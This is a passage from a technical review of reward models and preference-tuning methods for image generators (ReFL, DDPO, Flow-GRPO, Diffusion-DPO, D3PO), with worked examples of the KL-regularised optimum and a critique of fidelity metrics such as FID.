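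However, the spread doesn't reliably measure uncertainty. A gap of 0.85 with no spread and a gap of 1.41 with spreads of 1.5 both predict 70 votes out of 100, so the votes on a pair can't distinguish them. The spread also doesn't show whether labellers were careless or split into two groups with opposite tastes. The new loss raised accuracy on HPDv3 only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%, so nearly all of HPSv3's advantage over CLIP came from the larger backbone.

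*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a capable backbone can lose some of its abilities during preference training. For each picture, Su and colleagues gave the reward models a correct prompt and one with an error, such as the wrong number of objects or the wrong positions. ImageReward and PickScore were close to the 50% chance level on spatial relations. HPSv3 averaged 76.5% over all the tests, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.4% without any preference training. The comparison isn't exact, because Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting model, while Ma and colleagues report using the earlier Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues saw a similar loss when they fine-tuned a smaller model themselves.

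Reward models may learn to score pictures by looks alone, because the two pictures in an ordinary pair often differ in both looks and content, and looks are enough to predict many of the labels. To counter this, Su and colleagues made about 37,000 pairs that each had one picture and two different prompts, and mixed them with about 120,000 ImageReward pairs. Any part of the score that depends only on the picture cancels in the new pairs, just as the prompt-only term $g(c)$ cancels in ordinary ones, so the network has to check the picture against the prompt. The resulting model predicted 66.3% of ImageReward's held-out choices, about as many as the best existing models, and did much better on the visual tests.

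A reward model can also be built from an image generator. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. It compresses the picture into the form the generator works on, adds a tiny amount of noise, and passes it through the denoising network with the prompt. It averages the network's internal features over the picture at four of the 38 layers, and a small network turns the result into a score. Trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on HPSv3's training data, it reached 77.6% on HPDv3.

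With the generator frozen and only the small network on top trained, accuracy was still 72.3%, compared with the 63.5% that Ma and colleagues got from CLIP. A network trained to make pictures has evidently learned much of what is needed to judge them. If the generator being tuned uses the same compressed form as the reward model, the reward model can score its output without decoding it into pixels. Scoring this way takes 54 milliseconds per picture, compared with 89 for HPSv3.

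### Accuracy on held-out labels

The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model predicts correctly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, or 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic. The last row shows how well one person's answer predicts another's.

| Reward model | Built on | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, 2023 | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
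| PickScore, 2023 | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2, 2023 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3, 2025 | Qwen2-VL | 66.8 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DiT-Reward, 2026 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| HPSv3++, 2026 | Qwen3-VL | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |
| Another person | – | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

Ma and colleagues reported 72.8 for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1 when they ran the released model with Pick-a-Pic's official scoring. Different handling of ties might explain the gap, but neither paper settles this.

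*HPSv3++* (2026) reports the highest HPDv3 figure, 86.7%, for its own model, which reached only 76.5% after the first of two training stages. The second stage adds a component that estimates how capable the generator behind a picture is, and gives the reward model a measure of how far tuning has progressed. This stage also uses unlabelled pictures to spread out the scores for each prompt. No votes support the extra spread, so score gaps no longer translate into vote shares the way a gap of 0.85 does into 70%.

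It is not clear why the second stage helps so much. HPDv3 compares pictures from different generators, so the model might be recognising the better generator and favouring its pictures. But accuracy was only 77.8% when the developers used a frozen component already trained to identify the source generator. The full method also did better on test pairs where both pictures came from the same generator. I would want an independent measurement before relying on the 86.7% figure.

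Some newer judges write out their reasoning instead of computing a score directly. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind predicted preferences better than every open model that computes a score directly. The judge was trained without a special loss for noisy labels.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

Over three years, larger networks have raised accuracy on ImageReward's test set by about two points. One reason may be that accuracy is already close to the limit set by disagreement between people. If a share $p$ of people would choose the more popular picture in a pair, a model that always picks that picture still disagrees with the remaining $1 - p$. No model's accuracy can therefore exceed the average of $p$ over all pairs.

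The agreement rate limits where this ceiling can be. Given the 65.3% agreement among ImageReward's labellers, the ceiling is highest, at 78%, if every pair splits 78 to 22, and lowest, at about 65%, if people agree on three pairs in ten and choose at random on the rest. ImageReward's own score of 65.1% could therefore have been almost at the ceiling or 13 points below it. The true ceiling is probably above 65%, since later models have passed that figure and Xu and colleagues took their test prompts from labellers who agreed more with the researchers.

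Filtering pairs by annotator agreement raises the highest accuracy a model can reach. HPDv3 has a 90% agreement threshold, so a perfect model should score far above 78% if the test pairs passed the same filter. This helps explain how accuracy on HPDv3 can keep rising while accuracy on ImageReward hardly moves. HPSv3++ went further with its own dataset, discarding the roughly 30% of human labels that two AI judges, one of them HPSv3, both disagreed with. High accuracy on the remaining pairs partly reflects agreement with those judges and may not carry over to pairs that people disagree on.

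Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman", meaning only that it predicts users' preferences better than outsiders who don't know what the users had in mind. The test treats the users' own choices as the correct answers, so it can't show that PickScore predicts their preferences better than they could themselves.

A model can beat an outsider at predicting users' choices just by learning what the majority prefers. Suppose 70% of people would choose image A over image B. An outsider who answers according to their own taste matches a random user 58% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority. A model that has learned the majority's taste always answers A, so it is right 70% of the time but wrong about every user who prefers B.

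## How the reward changes the generator

A developer can use a reward model without tuning the generator, by generating several pictures and keeping the one with the highest score, but this multiplies the compute needed for each picture kept. Tuning changes the generator itself so that a single picture is likely to score well. The tuning algorithms work quite differently, though most optimize the same objective or something close to it.

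### The objective and its optimum

Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the reference model produces picture $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $p(x \mid c)$ be the same probability after tuning. The aim is to choose $p$ to maximise

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}\right].$$

The first term is the average reward of the tuned generator's pictures. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the total when the generator departs from the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the tuned generator concentrates on pictures that the reference model rarely made. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0$, the generator would do best by producing only the highest-scoring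 picture for each prompt.

To find the best $p$, put both terms under one average:

$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log p(x \mid c) - \log\left(p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

The products inside the last logarithm don't generally sum to one over all pictures. Call their sum $Z(c)$ and divide by it, and they become a proper distribution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

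The objective $J$ is then $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, plus $\beta \log Z(c)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $J$ is highest when $p = p^*$. The ideal tuned generator therefore multiplies each picture's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

A picture that the reference model could never make still has zero probability under this formula, however high its reward. The amount $g(c)$, which comparisons cannot determine, has no effect here, because adding it to the reward multiplies every picture's weight for that prompt by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(c)$ cancels that factor.

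### From a 70% majority to almost every picture

Return to the two pictures of green dogs, where 70 of 100 labellers chose A and the fitted reward gap was 0.85. Suppose the reference model makes only two kinds of picture for this prompt, one like A and one like B, and makes them equally often. After ideal tuning, the odds of getting the A kind are

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = e^{0.85/\beta} \approx \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

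At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 7 to 3, so the samples split 70/30, like the labels. At $\beta = 0.2$ the exponent is 5, which raises the odds to about 69 to 1, so about 98.6% of the samples are the kind of image that 70% of the labels favored.

The penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, explains the difference. Going from an even split to 98.6/1.4 raises the average reward by 0.41 and produces a KL divergence of 0.62. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.62, which is more than the gain. At $\beta = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.12, so the extreme split scores higher than the even split even after the penalty is subtracted.

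The extreme split may be reasonable if each user gets one picture. Always producing A gives 70% of users the kind they prefer, while a 70/30 mixture does so for only 58%. But a user who asks for four pictures to choose from will probably get four of the same kind. And if the 30 votes for B came mostly from a minority who consistently prefer B, those people will hardly ever see what they like.

The result also depends on how often the reference model made each kind of image. If it had made B nine times as often as A, ideal tuning would give A about 21% of the samples at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.2$.

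Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five. A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. The second training stage of HPSv3++ also matters more than it appears to, because it spreads out the scores, which amounts to lowering $\beta$.

All these figures are illustrative and assume an ideal optimiser that reaches $p^*$ exactly. Real tuning stops earlier, uses a network that can't represent every distribution, and often replaces the KL penalty with something cruder. The table lists the main methods and what each one uses.

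| Method | What it needs from labellers | New pictures during tuning? | What keeps it near the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted training, 2023 | Labels for a reward model | No | Web images mixed into the training |
| ReFL, 2023 | Labels for a differentiable reward model | Yes | Ordinary training on captioned images, in alternate updates |
| DDPO and DPOK, 2023 | Labels for any reward model | Yes | Limits on each update in DDPO; a KL penalty in DPOK |
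| Flow-GRPO, 2025 | Labels for any reward model | Yes | Limits on each update and a KL penalty |
| Diffusion-DPO | Comparisons of existing pictures | No | The reference model inside the loss |
| D3PO, 2023 | Fresh judgements in every round | Yes | A reference model inside the loss, replaced every round |

### Training on weighted pictures

Lee and colleagues' method, which weights the generator's own pictures by their rewards, changes ordinary training the least. The weight multiplies the squared error of the noise estimate:

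$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{own pictures}}\left[r(x_0,c)\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web images}}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the web images count.

Weighting pictures by their reward is closely related to the ideal solution. Giving a picture twice the weight has the same effect as including it twice in the training set. If the weights were $e^{r/\beta}$, the weighted pictures from the reference model would match the proportions of $p^*$, and a network that fitted them perfectly would be the ideal generator. Lee and colleagues used $r$ itself as the weight. If $r$ is 0.7 for one kind of picture and 0.3 for another, and the reference model makes both equally often, a perfect fit gives a 70/30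 split.

If Lee and colleagues had generated new pictures with the tuned model and repeated the procedure, each round would have multiplied the odds by 7/3 again, and five perfect rounds would have raised the odds to 98.6/1.4. Repeating the procedure has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, even though the loss contains no $\beta$.

With this method, the network learns what to imitate but gets little information about what to avoid, because a picture with a reward near zero contributes almost nothing to training. Xu and colleagues objected that methods of this kind depend heavily on the pictures in the training set and improve the generator only mildly.

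### Following the gradient of the reward

Xu and colleagues' alternative, ReFL, relies on the reward model being a neural network, which makes its score a differentiable function of the picture. The picture is in turn a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so ReFL can use the chain rule to calculate how to change each weight to raise the score. A policy-gradient method uses only the score a picture received, such as 0.4, while ReFL also uses information about which changes to the picture would have raised that score.

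Training the generator on the reward's gradient is difficult because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to use just one step. They ran a 40-step process, stopped at various points, had the network predict the finished picture from there, and scored the prediction with ImageReward. Up to about step 15, all the predictions scored badly. Between steps 15 and 30, good pictures began to stand out. After step 30, the scores generally separated good pictures from bad ones.

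ReFL starts from noise and denoises to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 without tracking gradients. It then performs one more step with gradients on, predicts the finished picture, scores it, and passes the gradient back through the score, the prediction and that single step. When Xu and colleagues always used the last step instead of a random one, training was very unstable and the results were bad.

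ReFL alternates each reward update with an ordinary noise-prediction update on captioned images, and uses a scale factor to keep the reward's influence small. Xu and colleagues added both to prevent rapid overfitting. ReFL has no KL penalty to keep the generator close to what the reference model would have made for the same prompt. The ordinary updates are a looser constraint, since they pull the generator towards the captioned images in general.

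DRaFT and AlignProp, two methods from 2023, carry the gradient back through more of the denoising steps. This lets the reward influence features set in earlier steps, such as where the dogs stand, but takes more memory. None of these methods can use a reward that has no gradient, such as a program's count of the dogs or a labeller's rating of the picture.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Policy-gradient methods need only the reward's numerical value. Black and colleagues' DDPO algorithm treats each denoising step as an action by an agent. Given the prompt, the step number and the noisy picture $x_t$, the agent produces the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. It receives its reward when the picture is finished.

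Because each step adds fresh noise, the next picture follows a bell-shaped distribution around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$, with a known spread $\sigma_t$. The logarithm of the probability of a step is therefore simple to compute:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The training program generates a batch of pictures, scores them, and changes the weights in the direction

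$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

If a picture scored well, the update moves the network's prediction at each step towards where the noise took it. In practice, the program compares the reward with an average, so a below-average picture moves the predictions the other way. The program then discards the batch and generates another one. This takes a lot of computation, but the reward model always scores the current generator's pictures, and the generator learns from low-scoring pictures as well as high-scoring ones. DPOK, also from 2023, adds the KL penalty to DDPO's loss.

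Many recent generators use flow matching, a variant of diffusion that makes this approach harder. The noisy picture is a linear mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$ of the picture $x_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \varepsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Generation starts from noise and follows this velocity backwards without adding randomness, so there are no alternative actions to compare and no useful probability to raise or lower.

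Flow-GRPO (2025) puts the randomness back. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which documents an image generator from Alibaba, gives the modified process as

$$dx_t = \left[v_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_t\big)\right]dt + \sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is fresh noise. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ compensates for that noise, so in theory the finished pictures have the same distribution as before. Each small step is bell-shaped again, and the KL penalty for a step becomes a known factor times $\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. To measure how far the tuned generator has moved, the program simply runs both networks on the same noisy picture and compares their outputs.

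The other part of Flow-GRPO is how it uses the scores. It generates a group of $G$ pictures for the same prompt and turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method also divides the probability of each step under the current network by its probability when the picture was generated. Once this ratio moves beyond a small range in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective, which stops one batch from changing the generator too much.

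Subtracting the mean is harmless, since it also removes the unknown $g(c)$. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable, because it loses some of the information about how strong the labellers' preference was, which the Bradley–Terry fit estimates. In a group of two pictures, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the reward gap corresponds to a 55/45 vote or a 99/1 vote. In larger groups, nearly identical scores produce advantages as large as very different scores do.

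Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, reduce this problem by selecting prompts. They generate a group of pictures for each candidate prompt and keep the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward is large enough. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) instead changes the reward to the share of pairwise comparisons that a picture wins against the others in its group.

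A newer method, DiffusionNFT, avoids step probabilities altogether. It generates pictures with any sampler and converts each one's advantage into a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. It then adds noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary training, and minimises

$$\rho\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm b\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}),$$

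where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the network that made the picture and $b$ is a fixed number. Expanding the squares shows what this does. For a single noisy picture, the minimum is at

$$v_\theta - v_{\text{old}} = \frac{2\rho - 1}{b}\,(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

Training moves the network towards the picture when $\rho = 1$, leaves it where it is when $\rho = 0.5$, and moves it away when $\rho = 0$. DiffusionNFT is therefore close to Lee and colleagues' weighted training, except that it also moves the network away from bad pictures. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to tune two open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, on a combination of their Arena reward and their checklist rewards.

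### Tuning on the labels themselves

Direct preference methods do without a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the ideal generator to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Any tuned generator can thus be read as ideal for some reward, namely the one this formula assigns to it. Substituting that implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry rule cancels $Z(c)$, because both pictures share a prompt. With $x_w$ as the picture the labeller preferred and $x_l$ as the other, the loss is

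$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)\right].$$

This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. In the example of the green dogs, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 0.85. At $\beta = 0.2$ the log-odds of A over B must therefore rise by about 4.2, which gives the 98.6/1.4 split again. An ideal optimiser would reach the same result with or without the reward model.

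A diffusion model can't compute $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for a finished picture, so Diffusion-DPO substitutes the network's training error. The version in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* adds noise to both pictures and measures the squared error $e$ of the velocity prediction for each, once with the generator being tuned and once with the reference model. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\big(e_\theta(x_w) - e_\theta(x_l)\big) - \big(e_{\text{ref}}(x_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_l)\big)\big]\Big)\right].$$

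The loss falls as the tuned network improves at denoising the preferred picture relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Training can use a stored dataset and never needs to generate a picture, which reduces the computation needed. But because the loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, it can fall even when the network gets worse at denoising both pictures, as long as the error on the rejected one rises more.

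The size of $\beta$ depends on what it multiplies. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) sets it to 5,000 for Diffusion-DPO, where it multiplies small differences in squared error. D3PO, which works with the probabilities of denoising steps, uses 0.1.

The loss also doesn't require the preferences to come from labellers. *Anomaly-Preference Image Generation* (2026) generates images of anomalies from a few examples and takes its preference signal from real anomaly samples rather than human comparisons.

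### D3PO and its human judges

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, trained the generator directly on people's judgments. They started from the problem that DPO needs too much memory. Generating a picture takes 20 to 50 denoising steps, and applying DPO to the whole sequence means storing gradients for all of them. They estimated that this takes about 6 gigabytes per step, even when training only small add-on layers, and more than 100 gigabytes in total.

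D3PO applies the DPO loss to each denoising step separately. For a given prompt, it generates two pictures from the same starting noise in 20 steps, and a person chooses the better one. At each step, training makes the move that led to the chosen picture more likely and the move that led to the other less likely, both relative to the reference model. If the person declares a tie, nothing changes.

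D3PO assumes that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the corresponding step towards the other, which can't be literally true. A picture might lose because of a distorted hand that appeared in the last few steps, and D3PO would penalise its excellent start as well. With enough comparisons, such errors should partly average out, because pictures with good starts ought to win more often than those with bad ones.

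Yang and colleagues give a proof that their method amounts to finding the best reward model and then tuning against it, but the proof holds only approximately. It replaces the reward a path actually receives with the reward expected after a given step, and the two can differ considerably early on, when most of the picture is still undecided. The derivation also leaves out the normaliser $Z$. The normalisers for the two pictures cancel at the first step, where both start from the same noise, but they may not cancel later, when the half-finished pictures differ.

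The first tests of D3PO used a program in place of human judges. Depending on the test, the program picked the smaller file, the larger file or the picture with the higher score from LAION's aesthetic predictor. D3PO received only the program's choices, yet it did nearly as well as DDPO, DPOK and reward-weighted training, which used the actual scores.

To reduce distorted hands, Yang and colleagues generated pictures from the prompt "1 hand", seven from each starting noise, and manually marked the deformed ones. In training, every unmarked picture counted as better than every marked one. They labelled 1,000 pictures in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose considerably, though some deformities remained. They did the same with a generator of anime characters, using 442 prompts derived from game illustrations. The share of deformed characters fell sharply at first and then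 levelled off.

To train the generator to make safe pictures, Yang and colleagues used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "ambiguous beauty", and 1,000 pictures in each of ten rounds. They had one person label the pictures and a second check the labels, reasoning that people differ little about what is unsafe. They report that the tuned generator consistently produced safe pictures. They don't describe a test on other prompts, or with judges who hadn't labelled the training pictures, so the result shows only that the generator learned one labeller's standard on those 14 prompts.

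The largest experiment was about prompt adherence. In each of ten rounds, 16 people compared two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts. Five other people then judged pictures for 300 prompts from four versions of the generator:

| Version of the generator | Share of preferences |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Reward-weighted training | 18.7% |
| No tuning | 14.7% |
| Ordinary training on the preferred pictures | 11.0% |

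The judges chose among four versions, so an even split would have given each 25%, and this result is a clear win. The judges were not the people who had supplied the labels. Training the generator to imitate the preferred pictures did no better than leaving it unchanged, which suggests that much of the information in the labels was in the contrast between preferred and rejected pictures.

Yang and colleagues describe D3PO as cheaper than training a reward model. This seems right for distorted hands, because a few thousand quick judgements took the place of a dataset that someone would have had to collect. The claim is less clear for prompt adherence. Ten rounds of 4,000 comparisons come to 40,000, nearly a third of the number of pairs in the ImageReward dataset, and each comparison is used only on pictures from one training run. A reward model can score any number of new pictures from any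 number of generators. D3PO's advantage is that people always judge what the generator currently produces, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after their trouble with Pong.

D3PO weakens the tie to the original generator. In the human experiments, the model tuned in one round becomes the reference model for the next. The penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore limits how far the generator moves in each round, but not in total. With ideal optimisation at $\beta = 1$, and if raters' tastes stayed the same, five rounds would turn a 70/30 preference into a 98.6/1.4 split.

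### What developers report

Several technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the methods used to fine-tune widely used generators, and most of these generators combine at least two methods. The developers of Qwen-Image first ran DPO on a relatively large scale, because it takes little compute, and then a smaller round of Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO on general prompts and GRPO on prompts that ask for legible text in the picture, a known weakness of image generators. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists two stages of DPO, a version of GRPO that adds randomness at only some of the steps, and two further methods for realism and clarity. *NextStep-1* (2025) describes supervised training followed by DPO, which starts from 16 candidate pictures per prompt.

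Developers also still use gradients from the reward model. *Wan-Image* (2026) combines DPO, ReFL and a GRPO variant with an in-house method that uses the reward's gradient. The account of post-training in *Seedream 4.0* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback but doesn't name an algorithm. All six reports come from Chinese companies, so they don't show what OpenAI, Google or Black Forest Labs do.

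The reports describe their algorithms in much more detail than their labellers. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, annotators see several pictures for a prompt and pick the best and the worst, or indicate that all are unsatisfactory. For some prompts they also see a reference picture, and if the generated pictures fall well short of it, they mark the worst one as rejected. The section doesn't give the number of annotators or their background. *Wan-Image* mentions training "aesthetic" experts to annotate pictures and monitoring the quality of their work, which indicates that the labels reflect a taught standard.

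More than 200 evaluators from various professions compared Qwen-Image with its competitors, and 80 professional artists labelled pictures for the automatic judge that scored Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. Both groups helped to test the finished models, so these figures don't show how many people supplied the preferences that the models were tuned on.

Xu, Gao and colleagues give the fullest account of what labellers judged. People scored single pictures from 1 to 5 for quality and fidelity, and a vision-language model learned to predict the scores. A separate reward for portraits relied on labels for facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. It would be especially useful to know who judged attractiveness, but the report describes only the scoring, not the labellers.

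Xu, Gao and colleagues also compared a reward trained on single-picture scores with one trained on pairs. The generator tuned on single-picture scores produced better texture and fewer artefacts, which they attribute to the scores recording how good a picture is and not only which of two is better. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and the two groups of labellers had different instructions. Those who compared pairs had to consider the match to the prompt first, then structural distortions, then texture and aesthetic appeal, while those who scored single pictures judged only quality and fidelity. Xu, Gao and colleagues argue that good generators seldom mismatch the prompt or distort structures, so the labellers comparing pairs mostly judged texture and aesthetic appeal anyway. This may be true, but the instructions could still account for part of the difference.

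The final Qwen-Image-2.0-RL model learns from these rewards only indirectly. Xu, Gao and colleagues first used them to tune one model for generating pictures and another for editing them. They then trained a fresh copy of the original generator to match the velocity predictions of whichever tuned model suited the task. They call their reward tuning GRPO-based, but they generate the training pictures with a deterministic solver, so the update may be closer to DiffusionNFT than to Flow-GRPO.

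## Fidelity and what tuning does to it

Tuning towards a reward can damage qualities that nobody asked the labellers about. Researchers soon noticed this with fidelity, which is how realistic and free of defects a picture is, regardless of the prompt. Xu and colleagues listed some failures in their guidance for labellers: Spider-Man with more than two legs, a unicorn with several horns, a person eating noodles with their hands. A picture of a unicorn has high fidelity if its anatomy, lighting and texture are what a viewer would expect, even though no camera could have taken it.

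Fidelity is easy to confuse with prompt adherence, aesthetic appeal and diversity. Take the prompt "Two green dogs on the table" again. A beautifully lit picture of two green dogs on a table follows the prompt and can be attractive, but it lacks fidelity if each dog has five legs. A dull snapshot of one brown dog can be perfectly realistic, and so have fidelity, without being attractive or following the prompt. Diversity is a property of a set of pictures, so a generator that returns the same flawless picture every time has fidelity but no diversity.

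People can judge most of these qualities separately. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), more than 40 raters compared pairs of pictures on seven scales, including aesthetic quality, artefacts, anatomy and the presence of the requested objects, and they agreed more often than chance on all seven. But datasets don't always separate them. Xu and colleagues describe fidelity as whether objects are realistic, free of errors and "aesthetically pleasing", so their fidelity scores may partly measure aesthetic quality.

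### How FID works

The usual automatic measure is FID. A program passes a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and records a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, for each picture. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set. The covariance describes how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With $r$ for the real set and $g$ for the generated one,

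$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\left(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If there were only one feature, with spread $\sigma$, this would reduce to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the feature has mean 0 and spread 1 in real photographs. One generator makes pictures with the right spread but a mean of 0.5, perhaps because the colours are always a little too strong. Another has the right mean but a spread of only 0.5, because it makes flawless pictures of too few kinds. Both have an FID of 0.25, so the score combines fidelity with diversity. *TrioPose* (2026), which still uses FID, describes a low value as a sign of both.

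The formula doesn't include the prompt, so shuffling the prompts among the finished pictures would leave FID unchanged. FID also can't be used to judge a single picture, because one picture has no spread. In the example, even a perfect picture exactly at the mean of the real photographs would score 1, four times as bad as either flawed generator.

### Where FID and people part

Kirstain and colleagues compared FID with human rankings on 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. People ranked pictures from nine models, and the researchers calculated how often each model won, first by the human rankings and then by FID, where the model with the lower FID always won. The two sets of win rates had a correlation of −0.900, so the models people liked best tended to have the worst FID. PickScore's correlation with the human rankings was 0.917.

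The nine models were three generators, each run at three guidance scales, which set how strongly the prompt's influence on the noise estimate is exaggerated. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that guidance explains the negative correlation, because higher guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people usually like, but less similar to MS-COCO photographs. If so, the vivid pictures may have been less realistic, as their FID scores indicated. The raters chose the pictures they thought best, which need not be the most lifelike. The result is therefore good evidence against using FID to measure preference but weak evidence about how well it measures fidelity.

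Xu and colleagues tested six generators and found a rank correlation of 0.09 between FID and human preference. Six models are too few to establish much, and a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. The figure also depends heavily on CogView 2, which came last on both measures. Without it, the correlation is −0.6. Four of the remaining five models had FIDs between 17.9 and 20.7, so small differences determined much of the FID ranking.

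The two rankings also came from different pictures. The researchers judged only the best of ten pictures from each generator, made for real users' prompts, while the FIDs used pictures made from MS-COCO captions. But this probably doesn't fully explain why the rankings differ, since ImageReward's scores on MS-COCO captions still correlated at 0.77 with the human ranking.

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues in which FID underrated diffusion models' pictures of faces compared with how people perceived them. FID uses features that the Inception network learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled objects, so those features may suit faces poorly.

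### Measuring fidelity in 2025 and 2026

FID also has trouble telling the best current generators' pictures from real photographs. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the FID between several sets of pictures and a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The FID was 1.491 for a second set of real photographs and 1.482 for pictures from the generator RAR-XXL. By this measure, the generated pictures were as close to the reference set as other real photographs were.

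Xu, Cui and colleagues attribute the problem to the features the older measures use. A network that recognises dogs learns to ignore the fine structure of their fur, which many generated pictures still get wrong. They built a measure from a network trained on textures, and taught it to detect regions of real photographs that a program had blurred, filtered or made noisy. On this measure, where lower is better, real photographs scored 0.105 and images from RAR-XXL scored 0.981. They report that it agrees with people's ratings of realism more closely than the older measures do.

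The Inception features can't be the whole problem. KID, another measure, uses the same features but compares the two sets without reducing them to a mean and a covariance. In the same test it gave 0.145 for the photographs and 1.388 for RAR-XXL, so the features contained a difference that FID missed. The generators in this test draw ImageNet categories instead of following written prompts, and nobody has yet shown that the texture measure detects damage from preference tuning.

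Other researchers look for defects in individual pictures. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people painted over the artefacts they saw, and a program calculated the share of pixels marked. Agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance (confidence interval 0.56 to 0.89), which was substantially better than when people gave each picture one overall rating. But the share of pixels is a crude measure of severity, since a sixth finger covers few pixels and can still ruin a portrait.

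*GenShield* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which GPT-5.2 marks errors of structure, physics and distortion as present or absent. Human ratings of 50 images showed similar trends. Automatic detection of artefacts is less well established than one might expect from the number of benchmarks. *ArtifactLens* (2026) tests on five existing benchmarks for defects in pictures of people, and reports that no earlier work had used more than one.

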